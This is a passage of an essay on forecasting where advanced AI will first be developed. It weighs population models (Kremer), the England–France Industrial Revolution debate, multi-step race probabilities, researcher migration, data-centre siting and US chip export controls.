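Suppose instead that the breakthrough takes ten successive steps, and two contenders work through them separately with success rates in the ratio 60 to 40. The faster one finishes first 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a single step, because luck tends to even out over many steps. So if advanced AI comes from long, cumulative work, a modest advantage in effort matters more than the simple formula implies. This holds only if the slower contender can't copy the steps the faster one has finished, and in AI it often can.

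### Kremer's million years

The boldest evidence that more people means more invention comes from economic history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that inventing something costs the same however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. Kremer writes this as

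(dA/dt) / A = g × p

where A is the level of technology, p is population and g is research productivity per person. The left side is the growth rate of technology. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, points out the two assumptions behind the equation: larger populations have more talented people who can advance technology, and new technology mostly builds on what already exists.

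Kremer adds an idea from Thomas Malthus. Before modern times, better technology increased the population until average income fell back to its earlier level. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, later tested this across countries and found that better technology led to larger populations but no lasting rise in average income. Together the two ideas imply that population should grow at a rate proportional to its size, which is faster than exponential growth.

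World population roughly followed this pattern for most of history. It grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until AD 1, and by 0.073% a year from AD 1 to 1600. The pattern broke down only in recent decades, as people grew richer and had fewer children.

#### Five regions and a rising sea

World totals can't show whether larger places invent faster than smaller ones, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. Around 10,000 BC the polar ice melted and rising seas covered the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island (a small island near Tasmania) then had almost no contact with each other until about 1500. The regions had started with similar technology, but the larger ones had more people.

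| Region | Land area (km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 million | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 million | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 million | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 68,000 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 |
| Flinders Island | 680 | 0 | 0 |

Kremer ranks the regions' technology in the same order as their size. The Old World was the most advanced in 1500. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Australians were hunter-gatherers with boomerangs, spear-throwers and polished stone tools. Tasmanians had none of these and had even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

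If size had no effect on technology, the four regions that still had people would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, since there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 possible orders. With Flinders Island included, the chance is 1 in 120.

This is good evidence that size helped, but weaker evidence that population was the reason. A larger landmass also has more climates and more plants worth farming and animals worth taming, and the 1-in-120 figure can't separate their effects from the effect of having more inventors. The equation also fits the numbers only loosely. When Kremer set it to match the Old World's population density in 1500, it gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the actual figure.

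### Ideas cross borders

Kremer treats the Old World as a single region in this test, although it included China, India and Europe, because ideas had thousands of years to spread across it. Britain lost contact with the continent when the sea cut it off around 5500 BC, and it fell behind until immigrants brought farming around 4000 BC and metalworking around 2300 BC.

Kremer's result is difficult to apply to AI mainly because his regions were isolated and modern countries aren't. He says that once technology can spread between countries, even slowly, the equation no longer implies that larger countries will advance faster. His example is Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was far richer, because it had the skills and institutions to use what people elsewhere had invented. Similarly, England industrialised before France, which had more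 people.

If ideas spread freely, the population of the whole connected world affects when a breakthrough comes but is little help in predicting where. *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, 2018) offers a rival model in which people invent by combining existing goods. In this model, a takeoff is certain to come eventually, but its location is largely accidental.

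Kremer also thought in 1993 that research productivity often varies more between countries than population does, and gave China and India as examples of populous countries with low research productivity. China's population has grown by only about a fifth since then, yet its developers now make the best AI models outside the United States. Nearly all of its progress in research must have come from income, education and research spending. A forecast based on population would have made China a contender much too early, and one based on its research productivity in 1993 would have ruled it out.

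#### What stays at home

Defenders of the argument can reply that developers also need skills, capital and secrets, which move between places less easily than published ideas do.

The evidence on skills is fairly strong. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted about 494,000 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics, and treated two topics as close if the same people tended to write about both. They then looked at which topics each country specialised in, decade by decade, and found that countries were more likely to gain a new specialism if it was close to ones they already had. Papers that fitted a country's existing strengths were also more likely to be among the most cited.

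This makes national research easier to predict, though only up to a point. China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, but the United States began to specialise in language processing, the field that led to today's leading models, only in the 2010s. A forecaster looking at American specialisms in 2005 would have missed it.

The evidence from patent citations is more mixed. Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues (2025), in *Owning the Intelligence*, studied AI patents granted from 2010 to 2023 and counted which countries' inventors cited them. Among citations to AI patents from the United States, China, Japan, the European Union and South Korea, American inventors cited American patents 80% of the time and Chinese inventors cited Chinese ones 73% of the time. But inventors in the European Union cited American patents almost three times as often as the EU's own.

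Santarlasci and colleagues also estimated what helps knowledge cross borders. In their simplest model, two countries had about 0.6% fewer citations between them for each 1% increase in distance, and 73% more if they shared an official language. Distance and culture mattered relatively less once the researchers accounted for how many AI patents each country had and how similar the countries' technologies were. EU membership made no significant difference. So borders slow the spread of ideas, but a country with enough researchers of its own can still learn a great deal from abroad.

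Secrecy and the need for capital probably limit the spread of advanced AI more than distance does. But the barriers that keep chips and methods from spreading can change within months, when a government rewrites an export rule or a company releases a model, so they are a poor basis for a twenty-year forecast.

### What predicts patents across countries

Kremer's equation uses total population, which is reasonable for a world without professional researchers. Sandberg describes an extended version that separates out the people and capital a society devotes to research:

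dA/dt = B × (a_K × K)^β × (a_L × L)^γ × A^θ

Here K is capital, L is labour, a_K and a_L are the shares of capital and labour that go into research, and B is a constant. The exponents set how much each input counts. A country where 1% of workers do research has ten times the research labour of an equally populous country where 0.1% do.

In the standard study of how much these inputs matter, *The determinants of national innovative capacity*, Furman, Porter and Stern (2002) followed 17 rich countries from 1973 to 1996. They counted the US patents granted to inventors from each country, on the grounds that people rarely pay for a foreign patent unless they expect the invention to be valuable. They then compared these counts with each country's size, wealth and research three years earlier.

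Population alone accounted for 68% of the variation in patents (in logarithms), and the number of scientists and engineers for 89%. A country with 10% more scientists and engineers had about 12% more patents, which is close to the proportionality the argument depends on. However, the estimated effect was much smaller once Furman and colleagues controlled for how many patents a country already had.

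Population did worse when combined with other measures. Among countries with the same total income and the same number of scientists and engineers, the more populous ones had fewer patents. This makes sense because the same total income spread over more people means less income per person. Population seems to help mainly by supplying researchers and the money to pay them.

Furman and colleagues found that policy mattered as well. Education spending, patent protection, openness to trade, the share of research that companies paid for and similar measures explained more than a quarter of the variation that remained after allowing for wealth, research staff and research spending. Spending an extra 1% of national income on education went with about 11% more patents, and an extra point for patent protection on a ten-point scale went with about 22% more. The patent protection scores came from a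 survey of business executives, who may have given high marks to countries they already knew were inventive.

Their fullest model accounted for about 98% of the variation, but there are three reasons not to conclude that national innovation is almost completely predictable. First, past patents and a time trend alone accounted for 96%, so the model mostly shows that inventive countries stay inventive. Second, the sample ranged from New Zealand to the United States, and it is much easier to predict that the United States will get more patents than New Zealand than to choose between two large contenders. Third, luck averages out over thousands of patents a year, but not in a single breakthrough.

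The sample also left out China, South Korea and Taiwan, which are now central to AI. Furman and colleagues saw their 17 countries becoming more alike, as Japan, Germany and Sweden caught up with the United States and Switzerland. They suggested that new technologies might be less concentrated than they had been after the Second World War, which has so far been wrong for frontier AI.

Size still matters in newer work on AI. Steinert's (2025) master's thesis, *Determinants of AI Collaborations, Patents, and Investments*, covered 176 countries from 2013 to 2022 and found that economic size, level of development and distance all had significant effects on AI research partnerships, patents and investment. These results describe the whole field, though, and only a small part of it is trying to build advanced AI.

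### Many people, few researchers

The average country in Furman and colleagues' study had 42.4 million people and about 226,000 full-time scientists and engineers, or roughly one person in 190. Far fewer people do frontier AI research, and their number depends much less on population size. India has about four times as many people as the United States but, by Stanford HAI's count, less than a quarter as many leading AI authors and inventors. *Unveiling the Technological Potential of Innovation Ecosystems* (Moscatelli, Chacua and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern among countries: most can take part in trade and many do advanced research, but far fewer produce a significant number of patents.

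Population doesn't predict the order of the two leading countries any better. China has about four times as many people as the United States. In Santarlasci and colleagues' data, China has 16 times as many patents of all kinds but only 2.7 times as many AI patents, and American AI patents have received 1.8 times as many citations as Chinese ones. Some of the citation gap exists because many Chinese patents are newer and have had less time to be cited. But the United States is also ahead in notable models and compute.

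Small groups can also grow much faster than populations. Suppose one country has a billion people, of whom one in a million does frontier research, and another has 100 million people, of whom 20 in a million do. The smaller country then has 2,000 frontier researchers and the larger one has 1,000. The larger country could train or hire another 1,000 in perhaps a few years, but the smaller country could not catch up in population within a century. A large population makes it easier to find those 1,000 people, but it does not show whether anyone will pay them or give them enough chips.

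## The objection from chance: one event cannot show why it happened there

Kremer's isolated regions suggest that larger places tend to get ahead over thousands of years, but they don't explain why one country makes a particular breakthrough before its neighbours. The obvious case to study is the Industrial Revolution, the shift to machines and factories that began in England in the late eighteenth century. If some condition explains why it began there, forecasters could look for the same condition today. In *Industrial Revolution in England and France* (1975), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts argued that we can't identify such a condition from the English case, because it happened only once.

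### Why a single case is not enough

Historians usually compared England with France, the leading power on the Continent, and looked for something that only England had. Crafts, who published a version of the paper in 1977, found that they gave many different answers. One historian blamed traditional farming on the Continent, another thought the British had different personalities, and a third listed technological, social, economic, political and cultural advantages.

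Crafts narrows the question to why two machines for spinning cotton, James Hargreaves's spinning jenny and Richard Arkwright's water frame, came from England. He assumes that if France had invented them first, it would have had the first industrial revolution.

A general law would settle it, in the form "whenever a country has conditions A, it industrialises", but historians don't have one. The alternative is a regression, which compares many cases to estimate how much each condition contributes to an outcome:

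Y = a + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₙXₙ + e

Here Y is the date of the decisive inventions, the Xs are conditions such as wages or schooling, and each b is the effect of one condition. The error term, e, is the part of Y that the conditions don't explain.

Nobody can estimate these effects from one observation, because any condition can be made to fit a single case perfectly. Adding the countries that industrialised later doesn't help much, because there are few of them, their conditions tended to change together, and they were imitating England.

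Crafts thinks the equation is still useful because it shows what the historians were taking for granted. Some of the effects could be negative, in which case England industrialised despite a feature that historians credit for it. Because of the error term, the same conditions could also have led to a different date, so the country with worse conditions could have come first.

Crafts takes seriously the possibility that some of the error term is real chance, though most historians would say it only reflects ignorance and that a complete list of causes would leave nothing unexplained. His example is a football match in the 1932–33 FA Cup, when Walsall, a third-division side, beat Arsenal, that season's league champions, 2–0. Nobody concludes that Walsall would have won most of a long series of matches, but we know that only because both teams played many other matches. England and France raced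 to industrialize only once. A good journalist can still explain how Walsall won on the day, and Crafts thinks historians should aim for accounts of that kind.

Early luck can also change the later odds, as it does in the urn model of city growth. Crafts points out that England could have been the clear favourite to make the next invention in 1790 without having been the favourite in 1740.

Crafts claimed only that nobody had shown that England had a better chance than France. He did not claim that France had the better chance, or that the Industrial Revolution was pure luck.

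### Invention in England and France

The argument matters more because England was not obviously far ahead of France before the inventions. The figures Crafts cites show two similar economies. Between 1700 and 1780, income per person grew by 27% in France and 29% in Britain. French industrial output more than quadrupled, while Britain's roughly doubled. By 1780 France used more cotton than Britain and made more than twice as much iron, although Britain was ahead on both per person.

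France also had plenty of inventors. It granted more patents than England in the first half of the eighteenth century, even though its laws probably caused patent counts to understate French inventiveness. French inventors came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice in the 1740s and 1750s. The machine was simple enough that their success would hardly have been surprising.

Crafts noticed that historians who disagreed about the causes of invention still tended to describe it as an uncertain search. Prices and demand affect how many people search and what they look for, and existing knowledge affects their chances, but none of this fixes the date of a discovery. In the 1730s, British ironmasters began looking for a way to make wrought iron with coal, and finding one took them half a century. People have always wanted better medicine, but progress had to wait for bacteriology,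 which developed in the late nineteenth century.

This is why Crafts separates "why England?" from "why the eighteenth century?". Suppose, for illustration, that European inventors together had a 3% chance each year of making the decisive inventions. They would have had a 95% chance of making them between 1700 and 1800, but only a 26% chance of making them in the first decade. A historian could explain why the inventions were almost certain to come in that century, but not why they came in a particular decade or country. Similarly, a forecaster might have good reasons to expect advanced AI by a certain date but very little idea who will build it.

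### How much one win tells us

If England's success rate had been three times France's, France would still have won a quarter of the time under the race model's formula. In those cases, historians would be looking for the roots of a French superiority that didn't exist.

Now take a historian who is undecided between two possibilities: England's rate was three times France's, or the two rates were equal. England's victory had a 75% chance in the first case and a 50% chance in the second. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability of "three times":

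(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6

The historian's belief has risen only from 50% to 60%. Even belief in a theory that made England certain to win would rise only from 50% to 67%. Crafts's claim that the result is no evidence about the odds beforehand is slightly too strong, but one win is very weak evidence.

If a laboratory in San Francisco builds advanced AI first, that alone will be weak evidence that San Francisco was the most likely place, no matter how many people later explain why it had to happen there.

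### The replies

The economic historian W. W. Rostow, whose figures on the two economies Crafts had used, answered him in a comment called *No Random Walk*. Rostow (1973), in *The Beginnings of Modern Growth in Europe*, had already traced Britain's surge to government policies driven by rivalry between states, the growth of international trade, and the scientific revolution. But France also had rivals, trade and scientists. In the same essay, Rostow wrote that Britain stood out for the scale of its inventive effort and the number of its entrepreneurs. That might be true, but Crafts objects that historians infer Britain's advantage from the fact that it won. He quotes another historian's complaint that, in Rostow's theory of growth, growth started because the preconditions were complete, and we know they were complete because growth started.

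#### Many tosses of the coin

Joel Mokyr questioned whether the Industrial Revolution was only one event, since by 1830 Britain led in industries from papermaking to engineering and chemicals. In his *Editor's Introduction* to a collection on the Industrial Revolution, he writes that if a coin comes up heads once, there may be nothing to explain, but dozens of heads in a row would make anyone suspect the coin.

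The race model supports him, provided that we know how far the loser got as well as who won. Suppose each country had to complete five steps, and the undecided historian knows how many France had completed when England finished. If France had completed none, belief in "three times" rises from 50% to 88%. If France had completed four, it falls to 32%, because a contender three times as fast would rarely win so narrowly.

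Britain's record was mixed. Mokyr lists important inventions that came from abroad, many of them from France, including chlorine bleaching, food canning and the Jacquard loom. He thinks Britain's strength was in improving inventions and putting them to use. He also says the tosses have to be independent. If success in cotton led to success in machine-making, the two are closer to one toss than two.

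#### High wages and cheap coal

The best-known economic explanation comes from Robert Allen's *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2010), which argues that the ideas behind the famous inventions were often banal and that the hard part was years of expensive development. People paid for that work only where the finished machine would be profitable. Britain had high wages, which Allen traces to its success in trade, and very cheap coal, so machines that replaced workers and burned fuel were profitable there first.

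The steam engine fits this well. Italian, German and French scientists did much of the underlying research on air pressure, but an Englishman, Thomas Newcomen, developed the first successful engine in 1712. Its main use was pumping water out of mines, and Britain had Europe's largest mining industry. An early engine burned 44 pounds of coal for each horsepower-hour, which hardly mattered at a coal mine. By 1847 the best engines needed only three pounds, so they made sense almost anywhere.

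The spinning jenny also seems to fit. Britain had more than 20,000 jennies in 1787, while France had 900 in 1790. Allen calculated that buying one around 1780 brought a yearly return of 38% in England and 2.5% in France. A buyer needed about 15% for the purchase to be worthwhile.

Crafts (2010), in *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, reworked these figures and found them less decisive. At the English price for a jenny, the return would have been 24% even at French wages, so low wages alone did not keep the machine out of France. Even at French prices, the return would have been 18% if French spinners had used their jennies for more hours than Allen assumed. A jenny would also have been very profitable in Philadelphia. English wages had been high enough to justify one since about 1650, more than a century before Hargreaves invented it. Allen's explanation therefore better explains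 why the British adopted the jenny so widely than why or when one of them invented it.

#### Skilled workers

Mokyr (2021), in *'The Holy Land of Industrialism'*, replies to Crafts's argument from chance by pointing to a different advantage, that Britain had more and better craftsmen. These were the instrument-makers, millwrights and engineers who could turn a drawing into a working machine. They made up perhaps 2% of the workforce, and most learned through apprenticeships. A Frenchman, Senot, designed a lathe for cutting screws a few years before the English engineer Henry Maudslay made his. Nobody built Senot's machine, while Maudslay's business prospered and trained many of the next generation's best engineers.

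Much of Mokyr's evidence here comes from remarks by people at the time. In 1786, for example, a French writer compared French workmen facing English ones to a naked man fighting an armed one. But the English had been using the new machines for years by then, so the remark may describe a result of England's lead as much as a cause.

Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2015), in *Roots of the Industrial Revolution*, avoid relying on a single event by comparing England's 42 counties, only some of which industrialised between 1760 and 1830. Two eighteenth-century measures, the number of small farms relative to large ones and the number of people relative to farmland, together explained about two-thirds of the differences between counties in industrial employment in the 1830s. Kelly and colleagues interpret these measures as signs of a well-fed workforce that already had experience of small-scale industry.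 Being near coal made no difference, and only counties with low wages industrialised. With more data, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution*, again found that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skills were high.

This result and Allen's could both be right, even though they look like opposites. Wages could have been high in England compared with France and still lower in Lancashire than near London. The county studies are better evidence than any comparison of two countries because they allow a regression on 42 cases. But the 2015 paper models how regions adopted new technology and leaves out invention, and once somebody in England had a working jenny, every county could use it. We therefore can't use the county studies to estimate France's chance of inventing it first.

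#### Crafts forty years later

Crafts (2014), in *Industrialization*, gives more weight to Britain's advantages than he did in 1975. He finds it fairly easy to explain why Britain industrialised early, since it had well-established markets, secure property, coal, water power and experienced textile workers. But these changed little just before the Industrial Revolution, and he still finds it much harder to explain why technology began to advance faster when it did. He thinks Britain probably had a small chance of a key invention in any one year but a large chance over the long run. That would make the timing, and perhaps even the place, unpredictable.

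### What a forecaster could have said in 1700

The table shows roughly what each explanation would have implied in 1700, alongside forecasts from population and income alone.

| Basis for the forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Population | France, with 19.2 million people to Britain's 6.9 million |
| Income per person | The Netherlands, about 50% richer than England |
| Trade, rivalry and science (Rostow) | One of the Atlantic trading powers, possibly France |
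| High wages and cheap energy (Allen) | The British coalfields |
| Skilled craftsmen (Mokyr) | Britain, if anyone could have measured the skills |
| Mechanical skills and low wages (Kelly and colleagues) | Within England, the north |
| Markets, resources and experience (Crafts) | Britain early, but not necessarily first |

Population and income, two of the main factors used to predict where advanced AI will be developed first, would have wrongly picked France for the Industrial Revolution. A defender of the method can borrow Crafts's reply that France may have been more likely to industrialise first, even though it didn't. This one failure counts against the method no more than one success would count for it.

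The correct forecasts deserve little credit, because the people who made them knew the answer before they chose what to measure. In 1700, twelve years before Newcomen's engine, a forecaster would have had to guess that wages and coal mattered more than population, science or good government. Coal cost almost the same in Amsterdam as in London, and Dutch wages were high too, so to pick England over the Netherlands, even someone with Allen's theory would have had to know that the engine would be developed at the mines.

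### One step or five

Luck matters less when a breakthrough takes many steps, as the ten-step race between close rivals showed. Suppose instead that one contender's success rate is a third of the other's. If a single step decides the race, the weaker contender wins 25% of the time. If each contender has to complete five steps itself, the weaker one wins only about 5% of the time.

If the contenders kept going until they had finished nine steps between them, one of them would have finished at least five, and that one would have reached five first. Each step has a 25% chance of being the weaker contender's, so the weaker contender's chance of winning is its chance of finishing five or more of the nine, which is 4.9%.

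The calculation assumes that finishing one step doesn't make the next any easier, and that nobody copies. The result is very sensitive to both assumptions:

| Version of the race | Weaker contender's chance |
|---|---|
| One step | 25% |
| Five steps, no copying | 5% |
| Five steps, each side can copy all but the leader's latest step | 10% |
| Five steps, each side copies every step at once | 25% |
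| Five steps, no copying, but whoever finishes the first step becomes three times as fast as the other | 26% |

With complete copying, only the last step matters, so a single draw again decides the race. In the final row, the outcome depends almost entirely on who gets the first step, which is Crafts's point about early luck.

AI has mostly advanced through many steps, and the rise in scores on Epoch AI's index looks more like steady accumulation than a single breakthrough. Anyone could use the transformer once Google researchers had published it, but companies now publish less, and Chinese developers follow about seven months behind. The race is therefore probably closer to the version in which each side can copy all but the latest step. If secrecy increases, the weaker contender's chance will fall towards the figure for no copying.

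American models topped that index without a break from 2023 to 2025. These results are less independent than the tosses in Mokyr's long run of heads, because a few companies produced most of the models, often with the same staff and chips, and each model built on earlier ones. The run is much better evidence that the United States leads at present methods than that it would be first to find a new method.

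A sudden change of method would make the outcome depend more on chance again. Suppose the stronger contender has finished four of the five steps and the weaker one none. Without copying, the weaker one's chance of winning is about one in a thousand. Then someone finds a different approach that could reach the goal in one step, so the first four no longer matter. The weaker contender's chance rises to 25%, or to 50% if the stronger one's experience is no help with the new approach. After 2012, deep learning similarly reduced the value of progress made with older methods.

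Forecasters can allow for such a change without knowing what it will be. They might think there is a 30% chance that one new idea will decide the race, and a 70% chance that the race will take the full five steps without copying. The weaker contender's overall chance would then be 0.7 × 4.9% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 11%. It would be about 18% if the new idea also put the two contenders on equal terms.

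## The objection that people, money and governments move

Researchers emigrate, investors send money abroad, and governments push some technologies and block others. Any of these can change the odds much faster than births or economic growth can, but the argument from size treats each country's researchers, money and policies as fixed.

Migration shifts the odds more than training the same number of new researchers, because one country loses each researcher that the other gains. Suppose two countries have 6,000 and 4,000 equally productive researchers. Under the race model, the first has a 60% chance of making the breakthrough. If 1,000 researchers move from the first country to the second, the chances become equal. Without migration, the second country would have to train another 2,000 to draw level.

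### Physicists in the 1930s

The atomic bomb is the best-known case. In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that uranium nuclei split in two when bombarded with neutrons. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an official American history (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first bomb exploded in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

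Many of the scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project were refugees. Fermi's wife was Jewish, and the family left for the United States right after he received his Nobel Prize in 1938, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Scientist Refugees and the Manhattan Project*. Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Leo Szilard had also fled Europe. Lise Meitner, Hahn's former colleague and by then a refugee in Sweden, helped explain the Berlin result.

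In 1936 a forecaster could not have known where all the scholars who had lost their posts in Germany would end up. Physics Today's *The scientific exodus from Nazi Germany* describes a directory of them from that year, which includes Bethe, Meitner, Szilard and Teller. Many entries, especially for younger scientists, end with an abbreviation for "unplaced".

The refugee physicists' contribution is hard to measure because their work was often secret and they rarely patented it. Chemists are easier to study. Moser, Voena and Waldinger, in *German-Jewish Emigres and U.S. Invention*, compared the fields that émigré chemists brought to America with the fields of other German chemists. Patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Most of the effect came from new people entering those fields, rather than from existing inventors producing more. If the same is true of other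 sciences, counting only the migrants understates what a country gains from them.

The bomb is a weaker case against the argument from size than it seems. The United States had the world's largest economy in 1938, so a forecast based on national income would have picked the right country. A forecast based on where the best nuclear research was being done that year would have done worse. Although a few dozen refugees could supply much of the physics, only a very large economy could build the factories. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and had cost $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

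### Where AI researchers go

The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) follows people who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It covers 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40% of the total, and treats the country where each earned their first degree as their country of origin.

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
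| Share of researchers working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Share with first degrees from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those Chinese graduates who work in China | 57% | 69% |

About half of China's gain came from educating more of the world's researchers, which is compatible with the argument from size, and about half came from more of them staying. In 2022, China had educated 46% of the researchers and 57% of those worked there, so Chinese graduates working at home made up about 26% of all the researchers. By 2025, the shares had risen to 57% educated in China and 69% of those staying, which brought the total to 39%. If the share staying had remained at 57%, the 2025 total would have been about 32%.

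The United States depends far more on migration than China does. Of the researchers working in the United States, 34% took their first degree there, compared with 97% in China, according to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*. A projection based only on American graduates would have put the country's share of these researchers at 13% instead of 34%. The sample also over-represents universities, and the leading companies publish little of their most important work. China's lead in this count therefore doesn't show that it has more people building frontier models.

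In the same study, there were 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the United States for every one of American origin in China in 2025, down from 46 in 2022. This ratio leaves out Chinese researchers who return home, though EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* could suggest otherwise, because it describes the one as someone who moved from the United States to China. Yang Zhilin took his first degree in Beijing and his doctorate in Pittsburgh, then went back to China and founded Moonshot, but this kind of count would treat him as if he had never left.

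Carnegie also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a net loss of 1,729 for China. These totals reflect moves made over whole careers. The American figure is the number of people in the sample who work in the United States minus the number who took their first degree there, so it could stay high for years after people stopped arriving.

The number of AI scholars moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with much of the fall in the last year, according to Fortune (2026), which cites Stanford HAI. Net arrivals fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025 on Stanford HAI's twelve-month average, so more people still came than left. These figures exclude researchers in China, so they may not cover the movement that matters most here.

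Recruiters counted more than 30 senior researchers who moved from the United States to China within a year, up from fewer than ten the year before, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η επιστροφή κορυφαίων επιστημόνων AI στην Κίνα ανατρέπει τις ισορροπίες* (2026). Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies. Thirty is a small number compared with the thousands in Carnegie's sample, but frontier teams are also small, and someone who has helped train a leading model knows things that aren't in published papers.

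### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, did not need many people with foreign experience. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people behind its first five papers. Of the 201 whose employers and universities they could identify, 111 had only been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had some tie to an American institution, and 31 of those had spent just one year in the United States.

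Some of the data looks doubtful. The authors' listed current employers include a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company, and the average author has 61 publications, which is a lot for a young company's staff. The publication database probably merges some people who share a common Chinese name. Such mistakes would tend to give people foreign careers they never had, so the true share who never left China could well be higher than the study's 55%.

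An update from the Hoover Institution in June 2026 covers seven papers and 356 researchers, with similar results. About 54% of those with known careers had worked and studied only in China. Of those who had moved between countries, 70% ended up in China, and those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there.

That 70% is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, because the study covers only people who worked on a Chinese company's models. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers go to America, 100 return, and 20 of those join DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek would find the 20 returnees and might miss the 900 who did not return.

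The DeepSeek findings support the argument from size more than they weaken it. If a country can staff a laboratory near the frontier mostly from its own universities, its population and education spending help predict what it can build. Migration then matters less for whether China can compete than for how many Chinese graduates the United States can attract.

### Money and machines

Money crosses borders even more easily than people do. American companies operate about half, by value, of the foreign data-centre projects that Richardson and colleagues examined. An American laboratory that can't find enough power at home can therefore train a model in another country. A forecast based on one country's power stations could miss that.

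The sites can't be just anywhere. Marshall (2026), in *The geography of AI*, lists spare land, water, a cool climate, fast internet cables and a robust power grid among the things that help. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency reported that slow grid connections were holding back new data centres. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the agency doesn't expect developers to build all of them.

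Local opposition is growing too. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

These obstacles mostly change where companies put their machines. A company that loses a vote in one county can try the next county, or another country, while its researchers stay in San Francisco. The obstacles would affect who comes first only if they slowed every American company at once. China would then gain because it has plenty of electricity, but it would still need the chips.

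Europe has the opposite problem. The European Commission plans seven large AI computing centres, called "gigafactories", for about €30 billion. They would give European researchers much more compute, but Europe has few companies ready to use machines on that scale for frontier work. If foreign companies rented the gigafactories, Europe would host advanced AI without developing it.

### Export controls on chips

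Governments can also keep people and goods from crossing borders. The United States restricts visas for some Chinese graduate students and researchers. China can impose exit bans lasting months or years on citizens who break its export controls in ways that threaten its industry or technology, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). The American control on chips, though, probably affects the race most directly.

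The control requires a licence, which the US government can refuse. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that met two conditions. The first was that the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, came to 4,800 or more. Nvidia's A100 could do 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 624 × 8 = 4,992. The second was that the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and the A100 could do exactly 600.

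Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, that was just as fast at arithmetic but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second. In October 2023 the government dropped the data-exchange test, so the A800 needed a licence too. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,400 on the first test. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories, such as TSMC's in Taiwan, make with American technology. They cover much of the equipment China would need to make advanced chips itself, too.

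It is hard to show how much these controls have slowed China, because nobody can observe a China without them. Crafts had the same problem with England. The best evidence that the controls have an effect is that Chinese companies lease data centres across Southeast Asia and buy from smugglers, which they would hardly do if they could get equally good chips at home. The short lag of Chinese models doesn't prove that the controls failed, since DeepSeek used chips from before the bans, and the gap might have closed without any controls.

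The controls may also have helped China's chip industry. Alibaba has unveiled a chip it calls the most powerful in China, and the controls have given Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from Huawei instead of Nvidia. But China set up a large state fund for chipmaking in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules, so some of this would have happened anyway. Huawei's output is also still very small compared with Nvidia's.

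A summary of the DeepSeek study from the Hoover Institution concludes that the controls may slow China but won't stop it, because it has so many skilled researchers. That seems right, though the study looked at careers and did not measure the effect of the controls. If the controls hold China back now and strengthen its chip industry later, they lower its chance of being first if advanced AI arrives soon and could raise that chance if it arrives later. A forecaster would therefore need to know roughly when advanced AI will arrive to say which country the controls help.

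### Sputnik and the poorer country

A government can also put a poorer country ahead by concentrating on one goal. In 1957 the Soviet Union had a somewhat larger population than the United States, but its economy was less than half the size. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957 and the first person in space, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. The United States launched its first satellite almost four months after Sputnik and first put an astronaut into orbit ten months after Gagarin's flight.

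The Soviet government had put some of its best engineers to work on a very large missile, the R-7, because its nuclear warheads were heavy. A rocket that could carry one to America could also carry a satellite into orbit.

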